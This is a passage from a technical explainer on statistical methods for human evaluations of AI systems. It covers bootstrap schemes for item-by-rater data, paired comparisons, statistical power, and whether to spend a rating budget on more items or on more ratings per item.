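$$\frac{0.5}{100} + \frac{0.1}{5} + \frac{0.4}{500} = 0.005 + 0.02 + 0.0008 = 0.0258$$

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the average, 0.16 points. Rater severity has the smallest of the three variances for a single rating, but it accounts for more than three quarters of the uncertainty in the average because the average covers only five raters.

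### One dataset, four standard errors

The evaluator could resample the same 500 ratings in at least four ways, and the table shows the typical result of each. The last column is the share of studies in which the interval would cover the true average, if the effects follow normal distributions.

| What the evaluator resamples | Standard error | Typical 95 percent interval | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
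| Single ratings | 0.04 | 3.31 to 3.49 | 41% |
| Items, each with all its ratings | 0.08 | 3.25 to 3.55 | 64% |
| Items, then raters separately within each item | 0.08 | 3.24 to 3.56 | 68% |
| Items and raters, independently | 0.15 | 3.10 to 3.70 | 90% |

The five scores for one answer share that answer's quality, and the hundred scores from one rater share that rater's severity. Resampling single ratings ignores this and treats all 500 scores as independent, which gives their mean a variance of about 1.0/500, or 0.002. The part of this variance due to rater severity comes out at 0.00016 instead of 0.02, too small by a factor of 125.

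Resampling items keeps each answer's five scores together, so the evaluator correctly counts the variance from the item effects and the remainder, which is (0.5 + 0.4/5)/100 = 0.0058. However, every resample contains the same five raters, so differences in severity between raters are not counted. The resulting standard error of 0.08 is therefore correct only for how much the average would change if these same five people scored another hundred answers.

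Drawing raters separately within each item does little to solve this, adding only 0.0008 to the variance. The strict rater might appear twice for one answer and not at all for the next, so the severity averages out over a hundred answers, whereas in the real study a strict rater is strict about all of them.

If the evaluator draws the raters once per resample and uses them for every answer, the strict rater's scores all drop out or all count double, much as they would if the evaluator had hired different raters. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, studied this method of independently resampling the rows and columns of a table.

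Owen's example was a Netflix dataset in which 480,189 customers had given more than 100 million ratings to 17,770 movies. Resampling single ratings would have understated the customers' part of the variance by a factor of about 646 and the movies' part by a factor of about 56,200. The average rating was 3.616 on Sundays and 3.596 on Tuesdays. In ten pigeonhole resamples, the difference between the two days averaged about eight times its standard deviation, so this small difference was real even after counting the uncertainty from both customers and movies.

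### Matching the unit to the study

Few studies have a fully crossed design. At the other extreme, each of the 500 ratings could come from a different crowd worker. The variance of the average would then be 0.5/100 + (0.1 + 0.4)/500 = 0.006. Resampling items would give the correct standard error of 0.08, because no rater's severity would affect more than one answer.

Most studies fall in between, with each rater scoring some of the items. The evaluator can still resample items and raters independently. As *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018) explains, if a drawn rater never scored a drawn item, that combination stays empty. The number of ratings therefore varies between resamples. Resampling raters requires a record of who gave each rating, which many published datasets lack.

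Prompts can also share a template. Suppose the hundred prompts are five variations on each of 20 templates, and differences between templates account for 0.2 of the item variance of 0.5. The item part of the variance is then 0.2/20 + 0.3/100, or 0.013, instead of 0.005. To include this increase, the evaluator has to draw whole templates first. In *Copying Before Suppression*, a study of how language models learn a grammar task, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) draw sentence templates and then prompts within each one. *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011) extends the independent resampling of two factors to three or more, which would suit a study with prompts, raters and rating days.

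The evaluator can recompute almost any statistic on each resample, including a median or the share of answers that score at least 4. To estimate the difference between two systems, the evaluator should compute both averages from the same resample and subtract. The severity of raters who scored both systems then cancels, as it does in the real data.

Agreement coefficients are an exception because resampling raters inflates them. A rater drawn twice agrees perfectly with their own copy. With five raters, any two draws have a one in five chance of being the same person, so if different raters give identical scores half the time, the resamples will show about 60 percent agreement. The evaluator can avoid this by resampling only items or by leaving out pairs that match a rater with their own copy.

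### Tracking raters across items

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how much the choice of resampling scheme changes the conclusions of a study. They used three datasets in which people had labeled texts and each label carried an identifier for the rater:

- DICES has 350 conversations with a chatbot, and all 123 raters judged the safety of every one.
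- The Stanford toxicity dataset has 107,620 social media comments and 17,280 raters, with the same raters judging all 20 comments in a batch.
- D3code has 4,554 texts, which 4,309 raters from 21 countries judged for offensiveness.

They resampled these labels in three ways.

| Scheme | What they drew | Datasets |
|---|---|---|
| S1 | Items and, independently, raters, who then kept their labels for every drawn item | DICES |
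| S2 | Items, then raters separately within each item | All three |
| S3 | Batches, then items within each batch and one set of raters for the whole batch | Toxicity |

Unlike S1 and S3, S2 does not track raters across items. S2 matches the scheme that gave 0.08 instead of 0.15 in the invented evaluation.

Pandita and colleagues used the resampled labels to simulate a comparison between two models that predict how people will label a text. The first model's labels came from a fresh draw of raters for the same items, so it imitated the human raters perfectly. The second model's labels came from a similar draw, but with a fraction changed at random. A good study should therefore detect that the first model is better. To calculate the p-value, which is the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the models were equally good, they compared the gap between the models with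 the gaps they got after randomly mixing the two models' labels. They repeated the sampling 1,000 times for each of nine budgets, from 100 to 50,000 ratings. They varied the number of ratings per item from 1 to 100 and used eight measures of how well a model matched people.

Tracking raters raised the p-values. With 30 percent of the labels changed and a budget of 5,000 ratings, the p-value for accuracy on DICES rose from 0.019 under S2 to 0.045 under S1. For mean absolute error, which compares the full spread of labels for each item, the p-value rose from 0.020 to 0.032 with 1,000 ratings.

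The next table shows the smallest budget at which the difference between the models was statistically significant (p below 0.05). The first number in each cell is for S2 and the second is for the scheme that tracks raters.

| Dataset | Labels changed | Accuracy | Mean absolute error | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | 30% | 5,000 → 5,000 | 1,000 → 1,000 | 2,500 → 2,500 |
| DICES | 20% | 25,000 → none | 1,000 → 2,500 | 5,000 → 50,000 |
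| Toxicity | 30% | 500 → 2,500 | 500 → 1,000 | 500 → 1,000 |
| Toxicity | 20% | 1,000 → 5,000 | 1,000 → 2,500 | 1,000 → 2,500 |

For the larger difference on DICES, the required budget did not change on these measures, though the simulation covered too few budgets to detect a modest increase. For the smaller difference, accuracy never reached significance once the simulation tracked raters. The best number of ratings per item also rose. For mean absolute error with 30 percent of labels changed, it went from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on the toxicity data.

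The variance formula predicts the direction of these results, but the budgets are rough. DICES has only 350 conversations, so the largest simulated studies reused the same ones many times, and Pandita and colleagues concede that oversampling is a poor substitute for collecting more ratings. On the toxicity data, part of the increase could come from similar comments landing in the same batch. Pandita and colleagues analyzed D3code only with S2, so it provides no evidence about tracking. Their models predicted people's labels, so an evaluator whose raters score stories or advice would need different budgets.

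### Two published choices

*LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023) tested whether people judge the accuracy of a long summary more consistently when they check it clause by clause than when they score it as a whole. Three people judged each of 120 summaries with each method. On a 100-point scale, the standard deviation between raters of the same summary averaged 14.0 for whole-summary scores and 7.8 for clause-by-clause scores.

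To see what this meant for each system's average score, Krishna and colleagues kept the summaries fixed and, for each summary, drew three raters with replacement from the three who had rated it. The clause-by-clause method gave narrower intervals, but both methods ranked the systems in the same order.

This is a reasonable way to isolate disagreement between raters, which was the stated aim, but the intervals are too narrow for judging which system is better. They leave out the uncertainty from the choice of summaries, and they capture little of the uncertainty from differences in the raters' severity, because the draws are separate for each summary. The same scheme would give a standard error of 0.03 in the invented evaluation. For the scientific summaries, each method used only three raters, all of whom judged every summary, so one strict rater would have affected all the scores.

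Armstrong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), by contrast, resampled the raters in *Strategy-first synthesis planning for complex natural products*. Ten chemists rated 148 steps from plans for making complex molecules, without knowing which steps came from an AI system called SynthEx and which from published work. Because the 1,040 ratings were not independent, the researchers drew ten chemists with replacement in each of 2,000 resamples and recomputed every step's average from those chemists' ratings. They chose this method before seeing the data.

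They compared the two sources using Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random SynthEx step outscores a random published step minus the probability of the reverse.

| Criterion | Cliff's delta | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | −0.01 | −0.09 to 0.08 |
| Elegance | −0.09 | −0.19 to 0.03 |
| Overall quality | −0.09 | −0.14 to 0.01 |
| Strategic value | −0.14 | −0.21 to −0.03 |

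Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the published steps had a detectable advantage only in strategic value, and that any true difference is small on every criterion. Both conclusions hold for other chemists judging the same 148 steps, but the intervals are probably much too narrow for new steps. If each source supplied half the steps, the standard formula for comparing the ranks of two independent groups would give Cliff's delta a standard error of about 0.10 from the choice of steps alone. The interval for strategic value would then run from about −0.33 to 0.05, before adding any uncertainty about raters. The true standard error could be somewhat lower if steps toward the same molecule get similar scores, and would be higher if the split were uneven.

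The chemists may not have been independent either. One of the three participating groups clearly preferred the published steps for their strategic value, and the other two showed almost no preference. If chemists from the same group share a standard, the group is the proper resampling unit, but three groups are too few to resample.

### Intervals for Bradley-Terry scores

The Bradley-Terry model turns pairwise choices into a strength score for each system. Because these strengths are not simple averages, the evaluator refits the whole model to each resampled set of comparisons and records every system's strength. Only differences between strengths are meaningful, so every fit must use the same zero point, for example by setting the average strength to zero.

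Suppose system A beat system B in 60 of 100 comparisons, which is a lead of 70 Elo points. When the comparisons are resampled and the ratings refitted, A wins between 50 and 69 comparisons in the middle 95 percent of resamples, which puts its lead between 0 and 139 points. If the 100 votes came from ten people who voted ten times each, the evaluator should resample people instead of comparisons. With a correlation of 0.2 between votes by the same person, the standard error of the lead rises from about 35 points to about 59.

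Comparisons also share prompts, which is why *WorkFactory* resamples tasks. GDPval has 1,980 comparisons per model but only 220 tasks. For a model that wins or ties 47.6 percent of the time, the standard error would be 1.1 percentage points if every verdict were independent, and 3.4 points if the task alone decided the verdict. The actual standard error is somewhere between the two, and resampling tasks estimates it without requiring the evaluator to know how closely the verdicts on a task agree.

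Refitting can fail when data are sparse. A resample may include no wins for a weak system, which sends its estimated strength to minus infinity, or no comparisons between two groups of systems. The evaluator should report how often this happens, since dropping those resamples would make the intervals too narrow.

Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called LMArena, at first computed its intervals by resampling votes. In their 2024 paper on the site, Chiang and colleagues compared the bootstrap with the sandwich estimator, a formula that needs only one fit, and chose the sandwich estimator. In its basic form, it treats each vote as independent, so it has the same weakness as resampling single votes when a few people vote many times.

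### What goes wrong with few raters

For several reasons, even the best of the four schemes for the invented evaluation gave a standard error of 0.15 instead of 0.16, and its intervals covered the true average in only 90 percent of studies.

Resampled raters vary around the average of the five real raters, and those five are always at least as close to their own average as to the true average of all possible raters. This multiplies the severity part of the variance by (R − 1)/R, where R is the number of raters. With five raters it falls from 0.02 to 0.016, and with two it would fall by half.

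But independent resampling overstates the remainder, because it counts it in the differences between item averages, again in the differences between rater averages and again in the single scores. In the invented evaluation, the remainder contributes 0.0021 instead of 0.0008. Owen shows that in very large datasets the method counts the remainder about three times and is therefore slightly too cautious, which rarely matters there. With five raters, the shrinkage in severity has a larger effect than this overcounting.

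Owen mentions correcting this overcounting by subtracting twice the variance obtained by resampling single ratings. In the invented evaluation, this would lower the standard error to 0.14, further from the true value, because the correction does not account for the missing severity.

McCullagh proved in 2000 that no bootstrap gives exactly the correct variance for crossed data, even for a simple average with no missing ratings. *Asymptotic results under multiway clustering* (2018) proves that the pigeonhole bootstrap becomes valid for averages and many other statistics as the numbers of items and raters both grow. But this result doesn't help an evaluator with a hundred items and five raters.

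Percentile intervals also make no allowance for error in the sample's spread. If five raters happen to be unusually alike, the interval will be far too short. Hesterberg calculates that a percentile interval for a simple average, meant to miss 2.5 percent of the time on each side, misses 7.7 percent of the time with 5 observations, 4.8 with 10, 3.6 with 20 and 2.8 with 80. When most of the uncertainty in an evaluation comes from raters, the relevant number of observations is closer to the number of raters than to the number of ratings. Armstrong and colleagues' ten chemists are few enough for this to matter, especially for strategic value, where the interval ends at −0.03, just below zero.

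### Comparing the remedies

Drawing one rater fewer in each resample corrects the shrinkage. With four raters instead of five, the severity part of the variance is 0.08/4, which is the correct 0.02, and the overall standard error becomes 0.165, slightly too large. This does not correct for the possibility that the five raters may be unusually alike.

A t-based interval allows for that. The evaluator multiplies the standard error by a number from the t distribution, which is larger when the data provide less information about the spread. For five raters alone the multiplier is 2.78, compared with 1.96 for a very large sample. In the invented evaluation, some of the uncertainty comes from the items, and a hundred items are enough to estimate their spread well, so a standard approximation puts the multiplier at about 2.4. The interval is then 3.4 ± 0.39, or about 3.0 to 3.8, which is wider than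 the percentile interval of 3.1 to 3.7 and better reflects the uncertainty from having only five raters. A t-based interval is symmetric, however, which suits an average but not a win rate close to 100 percent.

Hesterberg also describes an expanded percentile interval, which uses more extreme percentiles, such as the 0.1th and 99.9th for five observations. But resampling five raters can produce only 126 different combinations, so these percentiles depend almost entirely on the strictest and the most lenient rater.

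The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval, which Efron introduced in 1987, adjusts the percentiles for bias and skew in the recomputed results. It is a good choice for a skewed statistic from a large sample. For an average rating, which has little bias or skew to correct, it nearly matches the ordinary percentile interval.

The evaluator can also fit a mixed-effects model, then either put the three estimated variances into the formula for the average or simulate new studies from the model. According to Owen, McCullagh found that simulating from the model worked reasonably well for complete data. The model avoids both the shrinkage and the overcounting, and it can handle raters who scored different items. However, it relies on assumptions about how severity and the remainder behave, and five raters provide little information about how much raters in general differ. If the true severity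 variance is 0.1, the estimate will fall between about 0.01 and 0.29 in 95 percent of studies. An evaluator who treats an estimate of 0.01 as exact will get an interval less than half as wide as it should be.

For a handful of raters, a t-based interval built on the three estimated variances is therefore the safest choice. With 20 or more raters, a percentile interval from independent resampling is simpler and nearly as accurate.

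### What resampling cannot detect

Every resample contains only data the evaluator collected. A bias that all five raters share, such as the extra 0.3 points for long answers, is therefore in every resample, and the interval is centered near the wrong value. Hesterberg gives a similar example in which someone fits a straight line to clearly curved data. The bootstrap shows no bias because the lines from the resamples center on the original line.

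The same is true of missing prompts. Suppose a fifth of real users ask medical questions, but the evaluator's prompts include none. If the system would average 2.4 on medical questions and 3.4 on the rest, its true average is 3.2. No resample will contain a medical question, and adding more prompts from the same source would only narrow the interval around 3.4.

Variation between outputs is harder to see. A system may answer the same prompt well once and badly the next time. If it answers each prompt only once, the item effect combines the difficulty of the prompt with the luck of that answer. Resampling items includes both, which gives the correct uncertainty for the system's average over new prompts, but it cannot separate them. Suppose luck accounts for 0.2 of the item variance of 0.5. Running the system again on the same hundred prompts would then typically change its average by 0.06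 points, even with perfectly consistent raters. An evaluator who keeps the outputs fixed and resamples only raters omits this variation.

Measuring the luck requires at least two outputs per prompt. *CINEFORGE* (2026), which tests AI systems that turn scripts into videos, has each system make two videos from every script and treats the script and its videos as one unit. It averages the two videos' automatic scores for each script. Averaging reduces the effect of luck on the comparison, but the evaluator also needs the gap between the two scores to measure the luck.

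## Comparing two systems: how many items and how many raters

Evaluators usually want to know whether one system is better than another, and five raters can sometimes be enough to tell even when they are too few to estimate either system's average precisely. Suppose the system in the invented evaluation has a new version. The same five raters score its answers to the same 100 prompts, and it averages 3.65, up from 3.40 for the old version. The evaluator wants to know whether the 0.25-point gap would persist with other prompts and raters.

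### What cancels in a paired comparison

In a paired comparison, the evaluator subtracts the old version's score from the new version's score for each combination of rater and prompt, then averages the 500 differences. A strict rater marks down both versions, so the rater's severity largely cancels in the difference. Part of the item effect cancels too, because a prompt that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other.

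Subtracting the old version's score from the new version's does not remove a rater's preference for one version. If the new version is chattier and one rater likes that, all of that rater's differences will be a little too high.

| Source | Variance of one score | Variance of the difference | What the difference still contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 0.5 | 0.4 | The new version improves more on some prompts than on others |
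| Raters | 0.1 | 0.02 | Some raters lean toward one version |
| Remainder | 0.4 | 0.8 | Taste and inconsistency in both scores |

Subtracting one score from another cancels part of the item and rater variance. The difference has an item variance of 0.4 and a rater variance of 0.02. Without cancellation, both would double, to 1.0 and 0.2. The remainder does double, because a rater's random error on one answer is unrelated to their error on the other.

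The formula for the variance of an average also works for differences:

$$\frac{0.4}{100} + \frac{0.02}{5} + \frac{0.8}{500} = 0.004 + 0.004 + 0.0016 = 0.0096$$

The standard error is the square root, about 0.10 points. An evaluator who treated the two averages as independent would instead add their variances, 0.0258 + 0.0258, and get a standard error of about 0.23.

| Analysis | Standard error | Gap divided by standard error | 95 percent interval for the gap |
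|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | 0.10 | 2.6 | 0.03 to 0.47 |
| Treated as independent | 0.23 | 1.1 | −0.24 to 0.74 |

Both intervals use a t multiplier of about 2.2 to allow for the small number of raters. Both rows use the same ratings, but only the paired analysis supports the conclusion that the new version is better.

Raters don't have to see the two answers side by side. *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust* (2025), a study of whether people can recognize AI-written articles, had each annotator judge both human-written and AI-written articles in random order. The researchers chose this design because it reduces the effect of individual differences and needs fewer annotators. They hid the titles so that annotators could not easily tell which articles formed a pair.

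### The paired bootstrap test

The evaluator can also test the gap by resampling:

1. Put the differences in a table with a row for each of the 100 prompts and a column for each of the five raters.
2. Subtract 0.25 from every difference, so that the average becomes zero. The table now represents two equally good versions, with as much variation between prompts and raters as before.
3. Draw 100 prompts and, independently, five raters, with replacement, and average their differences.
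4. Repeat the draw 10,000 times and count how often the average is at least 0.25 away from zero in either direction.

The resulting share is the p-value. In the invented evaluation it would typically be about 190 in 10,000, or 0.019. A t-test that uses the paired standard error and allows for having only five raters gives about 0.027. Both are below the usual threshold of 0.05.

The p-value means that if the two versions were equally good on average, about 2 or 3 percent of such studies would still produce a gap at least this large. It is not the probability that the versions are equally good, which also depends on how likely an improvement was before the study. *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023) cites work showing that even experts often misapply p-values.

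### Why overlapping intervals do not show a tie

The interval for the old version runs from about 3.0 to 3.8, and the one for the new version from about 3.3 to 4.0. The overlap does not show that the versions are tied, because each interval includes uncertainty about how strict the raters are, and that uncertainty moves both averages up or down together. Most of it cancels out in the gap between the averages, which has an interval of 0.03 to 0.47.

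Even when two averages are independent, their 95% intervals can overlap although the difference between them is significant. Suppose two large studies, with different raters and prompts, produce averages of 3.40 and 3.73, each with a standard error of 0.10. The intervals, 3.20 to 3.60 and 3.53 to 3.93, overlap. But the gap of 0.33 has a standard error of 0.10 × √2, or 0.14, so it is 2.3 standard errors from zero and significant at the 5% level. When two averages are equally precise, their intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.92 times the standard error of one average, but the gap is already significant at 2.77 times.

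A non-significant gap doesn't show that two systems are equal. If the new version had led by only 0.05 points, the paired interval would have run from about −0.16 to 0.26, which includes zero but also an improvement of a quarter of a point. To show that two systems are practically equal, the evaluator has to decide in advance on the largest difference that would not matter, then collect enough ratings for the whole interval to lie within that distance of zero.

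### Statistical power

Power is the probability that a study will detect a true difference of a given size. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of two chatbots, one of which 65 percent of people prefer. A study that samples 100 people will find a significant preference more than 80 percent of the time, and 80 percent is the usual target for power. A study that samples 25 people will find one only about 30 percent of the time.

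Small studies also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 of them (72 percent) choose the same chatbot. Every significant result in favor of the better chatbot therefore overstates the true preference rate of 65 percent.

If the new version in the invented evaluation is truly 0.25 points better, the paired study has about 64 percent power to detect the difference. If different raters had scored each version on different prompts, the power would be about 17 percent, and the observed gap would have to be at least 0.49 points, nearly twice the true one, to be significant.

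Low power also makes significant results less trustworthy. Suppose developers test 100 changes to a system, of which ten improve it by 0.25 points and 90 make no difference. With a threshold of 0.05, four or five of the 90 useless changes will look significant. The paired design will also detect about six of the ten real improvements, so roughly 40 percent of the significant results will be false. With a power of 17 percent, more than 70 percent of them will be false.

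Doubling either the number of prompts or the number of raters cuts the standard error from 0.098 to 0.082. But doubling the raters raises the power to about 84 percent, while doubling the prompts raises it only to about 75 percent, because ten raters also give a better estimate of how much raters' leanings vary than five do.

For designs too complicated for a formula, Card and colleagues recommend simulation. Before collecting the ratings, the evaluator should assume a true gap and a set of variances, generate many artificial datasets, run the planned test on each and count how often it finds a significant difference in the right direction. The assumptions can come from a pilot or published data, and the evaluator should try a range of them. Card and colleagues advise against calculating power afterwards from the observed gap, which may be exaggerated.

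### Human evaluations in 2019

Card and colleagues also examined 97 human evaluations in papers from a large 2019 conference. Only 24 percent reported any significance test, while 63 percent marked the best result in bold or with a star. One paper used a power analysis to choose its sample size. Among the comparisons that used rating scales, 69 percent had 100 items or fewer, and the most common number of ratings per item was three.

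To find out what such studies could detect, Card and colleagues estimated variances from six existing datasets with many raters. They then simulated experiments with high and low variance, typically 200 for each design. They rescaled all ratings to 0–1, so a difference of 0.05 corresponds to 0.2 points on a scale from 1 to 5.

With high variance, as in most of the datasets, three raters and 100 items were too few to detect a true gap between the systems unless it was about 0.2 or more (0.8 points on a five-point scale). Even with low variance, detecting a gap of 0.05 with 100 items took at least ten ratings per item.

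Most of the difficulty comes from raters' leanings toward one system or the other. On a five-point scale, the standard deviation of these leanings was 0.16 points in the low-variance setting and 0.44 in the high-variance one. The invented evaluation, with 0.14, resembles the low-variance setting. With the high-variance figures, its standard error would be about 0.21 instead of 0.10, and a gap of 0.25 would not be significant. Pairing therefore helps much less when raters disagree about which system they prefer.

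The simulations may be too pessimistic about crowd studies, because they assume that the same few people rate every item. With three raters and high variance, the raters' leanings account for about 86 percent of the uncertainty in the gap, so adding items would barely help. But if 100 workers shared the same 300 pairs of ratings, their leanings would mostly average out. By the same formula, the smallest gap the study could detect with 80 percent power would fall from about 0.19 to 0.08. Each item would still get three ratings, so the improvement would come from having more raters.

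Treating ordinal ratings as interval data also makes tests less powerful. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practices, cites a demonstration of this by Howcroft and Rieser and a count in which 68 of 85 papers treated ratings this way. Mei and colleagues found that power analyses were still very rare in the papers they examined from 2024 and 2025.

### The case for more ratings per item

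Suppose an evaluator can collect a fixed number of ratings, N × K, where N is the number of items and K is the number of ratings per item. Several recent studies, most of them by overlapping teams from Google Research and the Rochester Institute of Technology, argue for fewer items with more ratings each. They compare models that label or score texts as people do, for example by judging whether a comment is toxic, and they treat the model whose responses are closer to the human ones as better.

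This work relies on a simulator built by Wein and colleagues. In both the simulator and the later bootstrap study by Pandita and colleagues, model A imitates people perfectly and model B is slightly altered, so a good test should favor A.

Wein and colleagues used the simulator to compare eight measures of performance and six ways of resampling. Methods that kept only one response per item generally estimated the p-value less accurately than those that used all five, so existing repeat ratings are worth using. Because every simulated study had 1,000 items and five ratings per item, the results do not show that an evaluator should buy more repeat ratings.

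Their way of simulating equally good models is also risky for comparing average scores. They mix the two models' responses to each item and draw both samples from the mixture, which assumes that the models are equal on every item. If the evaluator of the two versions did this, the simulated gap would vary by only about 0.05 points instead of 0.10, and differences would come out as significant too often.

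Homan, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, varied the number of items and the number of ratings per item. They fitted the simulator to seven datasets, including toxic comments, product reviews and hate speech, and concluded that even five to ten ratings per item are too few for many common measures. For one measure, the average distance between a model's mean response and the human mean, they needed between 2,000 and 100,000 ratings to detect a shift of up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. At the smallest sufficient budget, 100 ratings per item gave the best result in six of the seven datasets.

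Homan and colleagues conclude that more items are better when models are compared by the number of items on which each comes closer to people. Their results for real datasets fit this conclusion less well, since 100 ratings per item again did best in six of the seven datasets at the same size of shift.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026), in *Forest vs Tree*, extended the approach to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They fitted the simulator to five sets of labels:

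- Toxicity, DICES and D3code are the datasets they later used to study the bootstrap.
- JobsQ1 and JobsQ3 contain answers to two questions about job-related tweets.

They tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 ratings per item. For every dataset, at least one measure detected the better model with 1,000 ratings or fewer, and the smallest sufficient budgets almost always used more than ten ratings per item.

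The table shows the smallest sufficient budget for two measures when model B's label probabilities contain 30 percent noise. Accuracy is the share of items on which the model's most common label matches the most common human label. Total variation compares the model's full split of labels with the human split, so a model that calls a comment toxic half the time scores better if people are evenly divided.

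| Dataset | Accuracy: ratings | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: ratings | Total variation: ratings per item | Total variation: approximate items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| JobsQ1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| JobsQ3 | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

The item counts in the last column are the budget divided by the ratings per item. They show how much the result depends on the simulation. A single tweet was enough for JobsQ3 because the simulator adds noise to model B's answers on every item, so nearly any item will show the difference. Real systems may be better on some prompts and worse on others. If the evaluator comparing the two versions used only eight prompts, variation between prompts alone would give the gap a standard error of √(0.4/8), or 0.22 points,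 however many people rated each answer.

The preference for many ratings per item is also specific to p-values. At the same budgets, confidence intervals for total variation were narrowest with between one and eight ratings per item. *Forest vs Tree* did not test its recommendations on new ratings because collecting them would have been too expensive. Its simulator also treats ratings of different items as independent. When Pandita and colleagues later tracked raters across items, the required budgets often rose.

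Korn and Welty (2026) say in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for a general audience, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few. But they say that adding items helps more than adding raters when the goal is to match the majority vote.

### The case for one label per item

*Don't Label Twice* (Dorner and Hardt, 2024) makes the opposite recommendation for binary classifiers, programs that answer yes or no. It assumes that every item has a correct answer and that each human label is more likely to be right than wrong. An evaluator can collect one label for each of many items, or collect several labels for each of fewer items and take a majority vote. The evaluator then picks the classifier that agrees with more of the resulting labels.

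Dorner and Hardt prove that, with a large enough budget, one label per item gives the best chance of picking the better classifier. If each label is right 80 percent of the time and labels err independently, a majority of three is right 89.6 percent of the time.

Wrong labels shrink the measured gap between the classifiers. With one label per item, the expected gap is 2 × 0.8 − 1, or 60 percent of the true one. With a majority vote of three, it is 2 × 0.896 − 1, or 79 percent, which is 1.32 times as large. But spending the same money on single labels for three times as many items helps more, because it reduces the random error by a factor of √3, or 1.73. A majority vote of three never increases the expected gap by more than a factor of 1.5, however accurate the individual labels are.

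This comparison gives the intuition, but the proof needs more exact bounds on the probability of picking the wrong classifier. The proof covers only sufficiently large budgets. For smaller budgets, Dorner and Hardt checked nearly five billion combinations of budget and accuracies by computer and found no meaningful exception, so they conjecture that the result always holds under their assumptions.

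They name several situations in which repeat labels may still be worthwhile:

- The evaluator wants to know a classifier's exact accuracy, not just which classifier is better.
- New items are expensive.
- Labels are wrong more often on items where only the better classifier is right than on items where only the worse one is.

They also recommend first collecting several labels for a small sample, to see whether the task is ambiguous. The requirement that labels be right more often than not may not be met when wrong answers are persuasive, as happened with the hurried raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment.

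### Why the recommendations differ

The studies use the ratings to answer different questions. Suppose people are evenly divided over whether a comment is toxic. Model A calls it toxic 50 percent of the time, as people do, and model B 80 percent of the time. With one human label and one response from each model per comment, both models match the human label half the time, since 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5 for B. Counting matches therefore couldn't show which model is closer to people, even over a million such comments. Comparing how often people and each model call a comment toxic would show it, and a single comment with a hundred human labels and a hundred responses from each model would be enough.

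Comparing average scores requires much less data, but it can miss differences on individual items. In Homan and colleagues' simulations, the two models differ in how closely they match human ratings on each item. Model B's shift is equally likely to be up or down for each item, so the models have nearly the same average. An evaluator who compared only their averages would find almost no difference, however many ratings they collected.

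For the average gap between two versions, the variance formula favors more items. Suppose a fixed pool of R raters divides the work equally, and the budget allows T pairs of ratings, where a pair is one rater's scores for both versions' answers to a prompt. With K pairs per prompt there are T/K prompts, and the variance is

$$\frac{0.4K}{T} + \frac{0.02}{R} + \frac{0.8}{T}$$

Raising K increases the part due to prompts and reduces nothing else. The table gives the standard errors for 500 pairs.

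| Prompts | Raters per prompt (K) | Pool of 5 raters | Pool of 20 raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.080 | 0.058 |
| 250 | 2 | 0.085 | 0.065 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.098 | 0.081 |
| 25 | 20 | Not possible | 0.136 |

The table also shows why "more raters" is ambiguous advice. Using a larger pool of raters helps in every row where both pool sizes are possible, but assigning more raters to each prompt hurts in both columns.

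### Choosing a design for open-ended text

Most open-ended evaluations are meant to find which system gives better answers on average, so the average score is the right metric for them. The evaluator should usually collect one or a few ratings per answer, on as many prompts as possible, from a broad pool of raters who each score both systems.

Agreement can't be measured if each answer gets only one rating, so all the raters need to score some of the same prompts. With ten raters and 500 pairs, all ten could score the same 20 prompts and then divide another 300 among themselves. The standard error would be about 0.075, compared with 0.098 for the original design, and the power to detect a gap of 0.25 would be above 80 percent.

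Expensive prompts change the calculation. If adding a prompt costs as much as c pairs of ratings, the best number of raters per prompt is about

$$K = \sqrt{c \times \frac{0.8}{0.4}}$$

If a prompt costs as much as eight pairs, using four raters is justified. It therefore makes sense to collect several judgments of each output in tests such as GDPval, whose tasks are expensive to create.

Open-ended evaluation needs more ratings per item when the conclusion is about individual items. An editor choosing one story to publish needs a reliable score for each story. A researcher who asks whether a story divides its readers, or whether an LLM judge reproduces the spread of human opinion, needs enough ratings of each story to measure that spread. Homan and colleagues suggest adapting their method to generated text by modeling the ratings each system's outputs receive, but their experiments don't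 test this.

The share of prompts on which the new version appears better also depends on K. If the differences follow a normal distribution, the new version is truly better on about 65 percent of prompts. With one rater per prompt, it would appear to win only 59 percent, because noise reverses some close cases. With five raters, it would appear to win 63 percent. Adding prompts does not correct this understatement.

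One rating on each of 500 prompts is still better than five ratings on each of 100 for deciding which version wins more often. If we ignore raters' leanings, the 59 percent from 500 prompts would be about four standard errors above one half, and the 63 percent from 100 prompts only 2.6. This matches Dorner and Hardt's distinction between picking the better system and measuring exactly how good it is.
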